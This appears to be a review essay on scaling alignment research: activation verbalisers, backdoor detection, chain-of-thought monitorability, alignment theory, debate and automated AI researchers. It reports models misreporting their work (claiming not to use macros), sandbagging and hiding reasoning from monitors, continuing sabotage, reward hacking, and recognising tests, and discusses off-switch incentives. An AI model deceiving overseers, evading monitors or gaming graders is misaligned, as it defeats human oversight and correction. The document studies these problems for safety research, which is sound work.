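Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a harder test. An AI auditor had to find the hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, without seeing the training data. It succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 72–80% with an NLA and at most 26% without. Running ten audits is a simple way to use extra chips, but the researchers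 in this test knew the right answer. In a real audit, someone would have to recognise the one or two correct reports among the ten.

Training an NLA takes fairly little compute. For Gemma-3-27B, a model with public weights, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 chips, or 576 chip-hours. It raised the share of the variation in activations that the NLA could reproduce from 38% to 71%. Each doubling of the number of training steps adds roughly the same amount to that share.

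Running an NLA takes more compute than running a probe. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, or five million tokens for a 10,000-token transcript. With a surge of compute, auditors could read far more transcripts, but they still couldn't run an NLA on everything a frontier model does in training, as they could with probes.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method whose output is easier to check. The researchers trained a model to take any direction and write text that strongly activates it. Anyone with the original model can then run it on the text and measure whether the text activates the direction. The method activated 89% of the SAE features held out of its training. A judge shown its texts picked the right concept out of ten 96% of the time, compared with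 61% for passages found by searching 10 million tokens of ordinary text.

They also planted backdoors, each with a trigger that made the model write certain words. When the trigger was a theme such as Norway or violins, 69% of the generated texts named it, but none did when it was a three-digit code. This failure matters more than its share of the results suggests, because a saboteur would have good reason to choose an arbitrary code.

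Scale has left some problems unsolved. NLAs make false statements about the text the model has read, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat throughout training. General themes were more reliable than details, as were statements that recurred over several tokens. In the test with the hidden motivation, an NLA trained near the middle of the model's layers detected the motivation, but NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the layers did not. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* adds that an activation can contain a concept that the oracle doesn't report. An auditor who reads a description with no sign of a problem therefore can't tell whether the model has no problem or the tool missed it.

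### Audits of released models

Verbalisers have already helped find faults in frontier models. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the prompt gave any plausible reason for it, which led Anthropic's staff to suspect the training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. This confirmed their suspicion with evidence that didn't depend on the NLA.

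A case from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview is closer to scheming. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros (a kind of programming shortcut). It used one anyway and added a line saying it had not. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, but its written reasoning did not. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that its internal activity indicated it knew these actions were transgressive. This evidence makes an honest mistake less likely, and a log of the model's actions alone could not have provided it.

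NLAs have also turned up signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found such signs in 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although the model never mentioned the suspicion. The figure was 26% on a well-known coding benchmark and below 1% in real use. These percentages are useful for comparing tests but don't measure how often the model holds the belief, because researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of those tokens showed a sign.

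According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before staff could use the model as an agent. In a day, auditors can run their existing tools but have little time to develop new ones. A pause could extend the testing period to several weeks. Anthropic could also prepare by training an NLA on an early version of each model, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs still work well on later versions, though they did not study this closely.

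### Measuring whether reasoning is readable

Chains of thought are much easier to inspect, since anyone can read them. A common test of whether they are faithful is to change something that ought to affect the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2025 Anthropic did this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned doing so only about 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

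Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, asked a broader question: can a second model, the monitor, work out from the reasoning what the first model did? They call this property monitorability. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three types:

- Researchers plant a hint or make another change, and the monitor has to tell whether it influenced the answer.
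- The model solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps it took.
- The model produces work with a property that researchers can verify, such as cheating on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict that property.

The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

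Longer reasoning generally made models easier to monitor, and monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions. In a study published before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a "substantial decrease" in how easily Astra could be monitored through its chain of thought. Most of the decrease came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, and sometimes almost none. When its chains of thought were longer, Astra was mostly as easy to monitor as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. One exception was a set of health questions on which planted opinions shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified those answers in a way that looked independent of the opinions.

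Astra can also control what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. When told not to think about a trivia question, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk and still answered correctly. When OpenAI instructed it to underperform, it could do so without monitors noticing.

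This ability has limits. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning it needed for a hard task inside innocent text. When Astra had to sabotage OpenAI's code, a sensitive monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly every attempt. Most of these results come from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring. In a simulation of internal coding work, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

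*Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports a similar concern with Anthropic's models. In one experiment, models took over a task in which earlier steps had quietly compromised research. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6 and 4% for Sonnet 4.6. When it did, its written reasoning also failed to match its actions much more often than the other two models' reasoning did. A company that used such a model to expand its alignment research would be relying on written reasoning that is least trustworthy when the model is sabotaging the work.

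### Keeping reasoning readable

AI 2027's slowdown ending depends on faithful reasoning because the team uses it to learn how each training environment shaped the model's goals. If the reasoning were misleading, each round of training would favour models that write reassuring thoughts, and more rounds would make the problem worse. Safer-2 also has to oversee Safer-3, which humans can't fully read, so a mistake about Safer-2's goals would leave Safer-3 without a reliable overseer.

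Reasoning in text is informative partly because most language models have to write down intermediate results and read them back to work through a long argument. They pass each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of thought they can complete before writing the next token.

Training can weaken this link. In 2025 OpenAI penalised a model whenever its reasoning stated an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped stating the intention in its reasoning. OpenAI therefore aims not to put strong training pressure on chains of thought. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, the code that calculated rewards accidentally had access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, and Anthropic is unsure how much this mattered.

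The people who design a model's training need discipline to leave its reasoning alone, but they don't need more chips. If a company has already trained its best model without leaving the reasoning alone, money alone won't make that reasoning readable again during a pause. The company would have to retrain the model or go back to an earlier one.

Avoiding this mistake may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet the model's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still looking for the cause. A surge could help find it, since researchers could train many variants in parallel, changing one ingredient in each, and score them all with existing evaluations. Extra compute could also allow longer reasoning on sensitive internal work, giving monitors more to read. The company's management would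 still have to decide whether to give up some ability for a more readable model. OpenAI has said that it won't accept a decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment.

### If the best researchers don't think in text

A critic of AI 2027 argued in 2025 that AIs capable of taking over AI research would not reason in text at all. The argument runs as follows:

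1. Such an AI would have to complete, at least half the time, tasks that take a person about 800 hours.
2. Training a model to reason in text makes the tasks it can handle at most about 20 times longer, so the underlying model would have to manage 40-hour tasks without reasoning.
3. On the trend of earlier models, that would take about 6.6 × 10²⁹ calculations and 5,000 trillion tokens of training text, far more than developers could collect.

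The first AIs to reach that level would therefore need another way of thinking, which people might not be able to read. OpenBrain would then have to invent a new architecture for Safer-1 before it could begin.

The estimate is very uncertain. The critic's range for the necessary calculations spans a factor of more than 100,000, and the limit of 20 is a guess about a technique that was still new. The systems of 2026 are also evidence against a low limit on what models can do by reasoning in text. Astra, which still writes out a chain of thought, can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without a person guiding each step. But people still did nearly all the high-level planning for OpenAI's agents in August, so nobody has yet tested whether a readable model can run a research programme alone.

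Readability may disappear more gradually than the critic expected. Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could. AISI tests cited in the system card suggest that the length of task a model can handle this way may have grown about tenfold. Forkast reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which generally means running some layers repeatedly before each token, so the model can do more of its thinking without text. OpenAI is confident that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but that doesn't settle whether they helped it work without written reasoning.

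A company whose best model no longer reasoned readably would have to rely on other evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) already calls for audits that go beyond the chain of thought. Monitoring actions can catch a model that deletes data or copies its own weights. It is much less effective at catching a model that deliberately does poor safety research, because the result may look like an honest failure. Missing this would be especially damaging during a pause in which AIs do most of the alignment research. Probes could be run continuously to detect it, but researchers would need reliable examples of deliberate underperformance to train them on. Verbalisers don't need such examples, but they take too much compute to run on every token, and their output is sometimes false.

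The company could also go back to an older, readable model, as OpenBrain does, and accept slower research. It would need to have kept a capable one in working order, with staff who knew how to use it. If it had kept none, it would have to use part of the pause to train one.

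## Theory, formal proof and debate

Some alignment researchers look for definitions, prove theorems or design rules for checking work that people can't check directly. They need little computing power, but they do need time and good colleagues. Soares places theory among the work that must be done in sequence, where a surge would achieve little. His view fits some of this work much better than the rest. Researchers in agent foundations are still trying to define the problem. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has problems that it can state but not yet solve. Researchers on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, have a scheme, theorems about it and, since 2026, training runs on capable models.

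### Agent foundations

Agent foundations is the study of what it means for a system to have goals, make plans and reason about a world that includes the system itself. One standard problem is how to design a machine that lets people switch it off. Suppose a machine assigns 10 points to finishing its task and 0 to being switched off, and expects a 20% chance that someone will press the switch. Its expected score is 8, so it would give up as much as 2 points to disable the switch. If its designers raise the value of being switched off to 12, it will press the switch itself. If they set it to exactly 10, the machine is indifferent, so it has no reason to repair a broken switch or tell anyone about it. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) examined more refined schemes and found none that met all of its requirements.

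Researchers lack a precise description of a machine that accepts correction, so more chips wouldn't help here, and neither would a hundred people proposing other numbers. A better candidate usually appears only after someone has found the flaw in the last one.

Much of the work also depends on particular researchers. A commenter on Hobbhahn's *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) wanted AI labour to go to this area and identified the lines of work to support by naming seven researchers, nearly all with some version of "whatever he's interested in right now". A funder can't divide work defined that way among a thousand newcomers. The same commenter also asked for questions whose answers people can check reliably, such as theorems. Another reader warned that automating experiments without the theory would probably set off rapid self-improvement in AI before anyone had a framework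 that could hold up to superintelligence.

### Problems that ARC can state

ARC has turned part of alignment into a mathematical problem. Its researchers want to estimate how often a model would behave catastrophically without having to observe it in a test. If a model behaved catastrophically on one input in a billion, testers would have to try about three billion random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

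ARC's estimators work from the model's weights instead. They start with the statistics of the inputs and calculate the statistics of each layer's output in turn. ARC conjectures that for any type of network and any level of precision, some method of this kind does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random weights. Sampling needs a hundred times as many samples for each additional decimal place of precision. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports a method that beats sampling for wide, randomly weighted multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network.

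A real model's weights come from training and may contain something hidden. ARC therefore hopes to watch a network during training, record the structure that training adds, use it to improve the estimate, and then train the model until the estimated risk is acceptably low. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, describes the progress on each part with unusual frankness. The last column below is a judgement based on that account.

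| Part of the plan | State of the work | What a surge could do now |
|---|---|---|
| Estimators for random networks and other computations | Many precise problems, some solved | A lot, with mathematicians and AI systems working separately |
| Structure that training adds | No non-trivial example fully understood | Little, until someone finds good small examples |
| Inputs from the real world | Precise questions that need a lot of background | More, once ARC has split them into smaller pieces |
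| Defining the behaviour to reward | Hardly any recent work | Little, because few people know both ARC's methods and the wider field |
| Anomaly detection (optional) | No precise conjecture | Almost nothing |

According to the account, work on the estimators is "extremely parallelizable". One academic could study transformers, another Turing machines, and a third some system from condensed matter physics. ARC has also started a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve ARC's algorithms for random networks. A contest suits this problem because an organiser can score entries by error and running time, without judging whether an idea is promising.

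Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* puts the number of full-time researchers doing this work at one to ten, so even a tenfold increase would require at most about a hundred people.

Paul Christiano, who has returned to lead ARC, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. In *Returning to ARC* (2026) he describes two bets: that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and that finding the explanation for a neural network is practical, which he gives less than even odds. If ARC is wrong, he thinks there is a significant probability that it will find out within six to twelve months. He also argues for starting before any slowdown, because he expects immediate threats to take up most people's attention during the extra months, and AI systems may still do poor conceptual research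 then.

### Guarantees and their conditions

Learning theory offers guarantees of another kind. Suppose a learner can choose among a million rules and finds one that fits 1,681 random examples perfectly. With 95% confidence, that rule will be wrong on fewer than 1% of further examples:

(ln 1,000,000 + ln 20) / 0.01 ≈ 1,681

The guarantee holds only if the further examples come from the same source as the first ones. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test breaks that condition.

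*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends the theory to a family of tests. The number of tests a learner must see to do well on the others depends on how well the family represents what developers want, and on assumptions that connect the seen tests with the unseen ones. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues proposed combining a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves an AI system meets the specification. AI systems that prove theorems could do much of the verifying, but they would be less help in deciding whether the specification, like the family of tests, leaves out something that people care about.

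Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 to work on alignment theory, notes that mathematicians have proved long-run guarantees for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks. It aims to prove such guarantees for alignment under stated assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. Since the theories will be simplified, it expects experiments to remain useful even where it has a formal proof.

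### How debate works

Debate is a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can't judge unaided. One model gives an answer and another argues against it. A weaker judge, either a person or another model, reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards whichever side won. Researchers hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that both models learn to win by being honest.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates debate with a large change to a program. The critic claims one function returns a wrong value, and the programmer traces the calculation through that function. The critic disputes one step, a call to a library, and the programmer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the installed version differs from the documentation. A person can look up the version in a minute without understanding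 the rest of the program.

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, gave this idea a mathematical form using complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge with limited time who hears a single adviser can verify answers that have a short proof (the class NP). If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation took (the class PSPACE, thought to be much larger than NP).

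Debate reduces the judge's work by following only one path through an argument. If a claim rests on 99 sub-claims, each of which rests on 99 more, and each of those on another 99, the bottom level has 970,299 claims. At each level the critic picks the sub-claim that looks false, and the judge has to examine only the last one picked.

This assumes that the critic can find the false claim. Beth Barnes tested debate at OpenAI with human debaters who argued about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Irving, who had hired her, told 80,000 Hours that she kept finding flaws in the rules and fixing them until she reached one she couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so long and complicated that neither side knew where the error was. The honest debater could only object that there must be a mistake somewhere, which sounded weak. Researchers call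 this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided it by requiring debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that people could check, which gives up much of the saving. The 2025 protocol keeps the short path, but the critic now assigns a probability to each sub-claim. The other debater has to pick one and argue that its probability is too high or too low.

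Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. A critic who must challenge a single step at random has a 0.1% chance of picking the false one. Under the newer rules, the critic can assign every step a 99.9% probability of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 37%, and the dishonest debater can't show that any one of those probabilities is wrong.

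An honest argument with 1,000 delicate steps would lose in the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee that an honest debater can win only for stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusions aren't overturned by small changes in the sub-claims' probabilities. Their first definition of stability was mistaken, and so was the main theorem based on it. Three university researchers who later joined the project, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error.

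The same three then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the critic may pick a sub-claim or win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers on a subject support it, and a debater asserts that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, the debater must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. A critic who checks a random paper from those said to support the claim therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of catching a lie (1/6 divided by 2/3). If the debater instead asserts that 50 of 99 papers agree, a single false description could reverse the result, and the critic wins by pointing that out.

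With three such levels, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a liar, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of doing so at least once. Each debate ends with one human judgement, so this takes about 190 judgements, far fewer than 970,299. However, the number of debates needed grows quickly with the depth of the argument, and Li and colleagues proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions. Getting past that limit would require finding some usable regularity in how people judge, not just adding chips.

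### Experiments with debate

In early experiments, debate helped judges when the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't see. Without that advantage, judges did not consistently do better with a debate than when they answered the question on their own.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested both human and weaker AI judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took opposite sides on little-known scientific and technical developments, with three turns each of up to 100 words. Human judges chose between two statements before and after reading the debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one side instead, accuracy hardly changed (51.3% to 48.8%).

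The gain is encouraging but small. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 (57.6%) after it. With so few people, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. In a related test, judges read one debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could easily be chance. Confirming an effect of that size would take several hundred participants, who could be recruited within weeks given funding.

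AI judges cost less than human judges, and Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 decisions from AI judges, compared with 507 from people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly help. Among human judges, a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. If combining judgments continues to help more with human judges than with AI judges, a company using debate in a pause would need human judges as well as computing power.

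Those models argued but did not learn from the outcome. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model through debate. It learned to solve competition-style maths problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker model with fixed weights decided who had won. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

When the solver trained without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate with a critic closed 45% of the gap between the other two. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the two extra points because, on a task without known answers, nobody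 could tell when to stop training.

The critic had to keep its comments to 150 words or fewer. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing at length, which impressed the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to this kind of hacking unless developers restrict the players. Their limit worked, but it could also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw.

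Debate research could put a surge of chips to use immediately. Teams could vary the subject, the strength of the judge and the number of rounds in hundreds of parallel runs, provided they knew the right answers. Debate training is also slower than ordinary training, since half of each batch goes to the critic and the model has to learn in smaller steps. A company racing its competitors may refuse to accept that slowdown. Irving told 80,000 Hours that during a temporary pause, developers might accept safer algorithms that are two to ten times slower.

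More debate experiments on today's models may not show how debate works between much stronger ones. Irving says that current models can exchange only a few turns before their accuracy collapses, so obfuscated arguments may not have had a chance to appear. Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025). According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate did best for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the overseen model became stronger. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) assumes low stakes, where no single mistake is disastrous, so debate alone would not justify letting an AI system run a company's security.

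### What AI mathematicians change

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he found it with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day and announced the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody could have read the proof in a day, but people only had to check that the few lines stating the theorem matched the 1859 conjecture.

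A closely related example from ARC is estimating what share of the numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors. An estimator can treat each number as a coin flip and answer one half, without assuming that the numbers it hasn't examined resemble those it has. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, in the long run, the difference between the even and odd counts grows hardly faster than it would for coin flips. Before the proof, ARC wrote that the independence of these coin flips was unproven but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The proof therefore supports a guess that ARC's researchers had made on heuristic grounds.

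Some of ARC's open problems could be tackled the same way. Its researchers do not know whether a calculation from the weights can still match random sampling as the number of layers in a random network grows without limit. A company could now give that question to thousands of AI agents to try different approaches in parallel, and Lean could check any proof or disproof. The question also has variants for narrow networks and for weights that aren't independent. This part of alignment theory used to depend on a few mathematicians, but it may now be able to absorb a great deal of compute.

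Mechanistic anomaly detection is a harder case. It aims to tell when a model's answer looks good for the wrong reasons, for example because the model has tampered with a measurement instead of doing the task. According to ARC, a working method would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, but nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture. Thousands of agents would each propose a definition, perhaps with a correct theorem attached, and someone would have to decide whether any of the definitions captured the problem. Bowkis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, warn that human reviewers can miss mistakes on tasks like this.

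Lean would not have accepted a proof of the original debate theorem, because the theorem was false. But Lean could not have checked whether the corrected definition of stability covers the arguments that people need to settle.

AI can still help with definitions indirectly. Irving imagines people proposing ways to model a problem while AI systems derive the consequences, prove them or find counterexamples. A flaw in a proposed off switch might then turn up in an hour instead of a month, which would shorten each serial step without removing it. Current models might also propose good definitions, although Resolution judged in mid-2026 that they did not yet have the research judgement of the best people. Theorists could prepare for a surge by writing down as many precise conjectures as they can, along with what each would imply for real models if true.

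### The Alignment Project

The clearest test of whether theory can absorb money is the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research in many disciplines. Britain's AISI opened it in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, and the fund grew to £27 million.

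The fund therefore did not lack interested applicants. Grantees came from mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields, and many of the applicants' institutions had probably never worked on alignment. About one in 13 applicants succeeded, but among those shortlisted the rate was six in ten. OpenAI said its £5.6 million would allow the fund to support more projects that had already been vetted. At the average of about £450,000 per project, that would pay for roughly 12. It is unclear from these figures how many of the 700 or so applications rejected early were worth funding.

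The process was slow for a surge. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) scheduled decisions for 14 to 16 weeks after the launch, and AISI announced the grants in early 2026. A three-month pause would have ended before anyone received money. Each of the 101 shortlisted teams also spent four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor, which came to about 400 team-weeks of guidance. Ten times as many teams would have needed ten times as many sponsors who understood alignment.

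Results are only beginning to appear. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT received a grant to apply the economics of rules and incentives to controlling AI. In September 2026 they and Andrew Koh published *Mechanism design for alignment and control*. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) already cites it. Eminent economists can evidently produce a paper on alignment within about a year. It will take longer to find out whether such papers change how anyone trains a model.

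AISI had planned to open another round in the summer of 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme as unlikely that year, though AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Several members of the team that ran the first round, and Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, have left to found Resolution.

### Can theory take in many newcomers?

Those who doubt that alignment theory could absorb a surge of resources point to its lack of a shared method. A newcomer to number theory can learn what counts as a good problem from textbooks and an adviser, but alignment theorists disagree about which problems matter. A researcher who chooses the wrong problem can lose years of work even if every theorem is correct. Resolution, which wants theory to grow, writes that researchers acquire their judgement "through long experience and intensive mentorship". It says a shortage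 of experienced people is one of the bottlenecks on spending money, and it does not currently plan to hire anyone who needs substantial mentoring.

Irving answers that hardly anyone has tried. Alignment has existed as a field for 20 or 25 years at most, usually with few people and approaches, and Resolution knew of no large organisation devoted to its theory. He thinks the right definitions may be fairly simple. If so, outsiders who are good at inventing definitions might make progress in six months or a year on questions such as how to model an AI that combines speed with rules of thumb. He agrees that the outlook is poor if alignment needs decades of deep theory.

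The history of the debate theorem partly supports him. Three complexity theorists joined an existing project, found a serious error and helped produce a stronger protocol within about 16 months of the original paper. But the problem they took up already had definitions and a theorem. There is no comparable example of newcomers quickly settling a question like the off switch.

A larger test began in July 2026, when Resolution received $160 million from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). That is more than four times the funding of the whole Alignment Project. The grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The money will pay for researchers, AI labour and small and medium-sized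 experiments, but $52 million of it, nearly a third, depends on how well hiring goes and how much compute the work needs. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff by mid-2028, and it is recruiting from the same experienced researchers who would have to guide newcomers in a surge.

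## AI systems as the added researchers

Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, but a company can start a thousand more copies of a model within minutes. If those copies can do research, a surge of chips also increases the supply of researchers. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the cost of running one AI researcher at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. The $4 covers running the model but not the chips for its experiments.

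The value of using copies of an AI system as researchers depends on which parts of research they can do unaided and on whether anyone can tell their good results from their bad ones.

### Automating a pipeline and automating research

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, distinguishes two things people often mean by automated safety work. In pipeline automation, people design a procedure and AI systems carry it out. In research automation, the AI systems also come up with the ideas, choose the experiments and interpret the results.

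Monitoring is well suited to a pipeline. People write tasks in which an agent could take a forbidden action that a program can confirm afterwards, such as putting a particular string in a file. One model tries to take the action unnoticed, another tries to catch it doing so, and both train on the outcome. Hobbhahn thinks a company could spend a million dollars or more on this training and get steadily better monitors. Red-teaming could work similarly, with thousands of agents attacking a model using methods that people devised. For evaluations, he imagines a permanent group of agents continually improving a million complex test scenarios, while people decide which dangers the scenarios should cover.

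Hobbhahn expects research automation to arrive in steps. When an AI can work alone on a well-defined project for half an hour, its ideas are mostly useless. An AI that can manage four hours has a mix of good and bad ideas. The last step is an AI that can run a loosely defined project for months, with ideas as good as a top researcher's. In 2025 he thought that companies could already automate many safety pipelines, but he was much more sceptical about automating research.

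In the meantime, Hobbhahn advises building pipelines that a new model can join on the day it is finished. For a model that will monitor other models, the company would prepare tests of whether it colludes with them, a way to detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and tests for serious misalignment. Ways to measure whether a model recognises tests should come first, because a model that does can fake its results on the others. He also suggests that some researchers spend their time writing project proposals instead of carrying them out, especially for work that many agents could do in parallel. AI labour will do less to speed up physically protecting data centres or changing a company's habits, so that work needs to start early.

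### Grants that grow with the evidence

Hobbhahn has also proposed a way to pay for such pipelines, in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*. A funder would announce in advance that very large sums are available, then release them in stages. His example has these amounts:

| Stage | Compute and AI labour | Salaries and overhead | Evidence needed to go further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 million | $2 million | A graph on which a measure of safety rises with the money spent |
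| 2 | $10 million | $4 million | Perhaps four more points on the graph, with little sign of diminishing returns |
| 3 | $100 million | $8 million | Convincing gains in real safety, after which AI companies could adopt the method or a funder could try $1 billion |

The funder and grantee agree on the evidence before each stage begins, and the grantee has to publish the relevant details at the end. In the example, the first stage lasts about a year, while the second could take only a few months. A three-month pause would therefore mainly help projects that had already produced their first graph.

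Between the first stage and the third, spending on compute and AI labour grows 33-fold and spending on people grows fourfold. As one measure, Hobbhahn suggests counting the distinct, egregiously misaligned features that interpretability agents find in a model and that a human expert would confirm. If the number of candidate features grew in line with spending on compute and AI labour, and the number of experts in line with spending on people, each expert would have about eight times as many candidates to judge.

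A reader raised a different problem with this measure. A well-behaved model also needs features for terrible behaviour to recognise it, so the count could rise without revealing anything wrong with the model. Hobbhahn accepts that agents may be able to improve every such measure without improving safety. He would treat that as a useful negative result and end the programme. It would be harder to deal with a measure that had stopped tracking safety without anyone noticing, because the results would look excellent and the programme would receive its next $100 million.

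He considers monitoring and control the most obvious candidates for these grants. Apollo was building a monitoring product when he wrote this, so he has both experience and a commercial interest in the area. He is much less sure about conceptual alignment research. Current models struck him as surprisingly bad at it and inclined to give some answer instead of a good one. They are also hard to train on such tasks because the training is limited by the grader's understanding.

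### Alignment problems with a score

The best results so far come from problems where a program can score every attempt. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, set AI agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision: how to train a strong model when the only teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The researchers used a small model as the teacher and one about eight times its size as the student, and measured success as

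gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the student's score after training on the correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a task about which of two chat replies people prefer. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 within five days. They worked in separate sandboxes, posted their findings to a shared forum, and used 800 agent-hours, at a total cost of about $18,000. That is roughly seven times the hours two people would work in seven eight-hour days, so part of the difference comes from effort, which a surge of resources can buy.

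Not all of the winning ideas generalized. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another failed on coding. The team also tried one of the stronger ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, and the score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, and add that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

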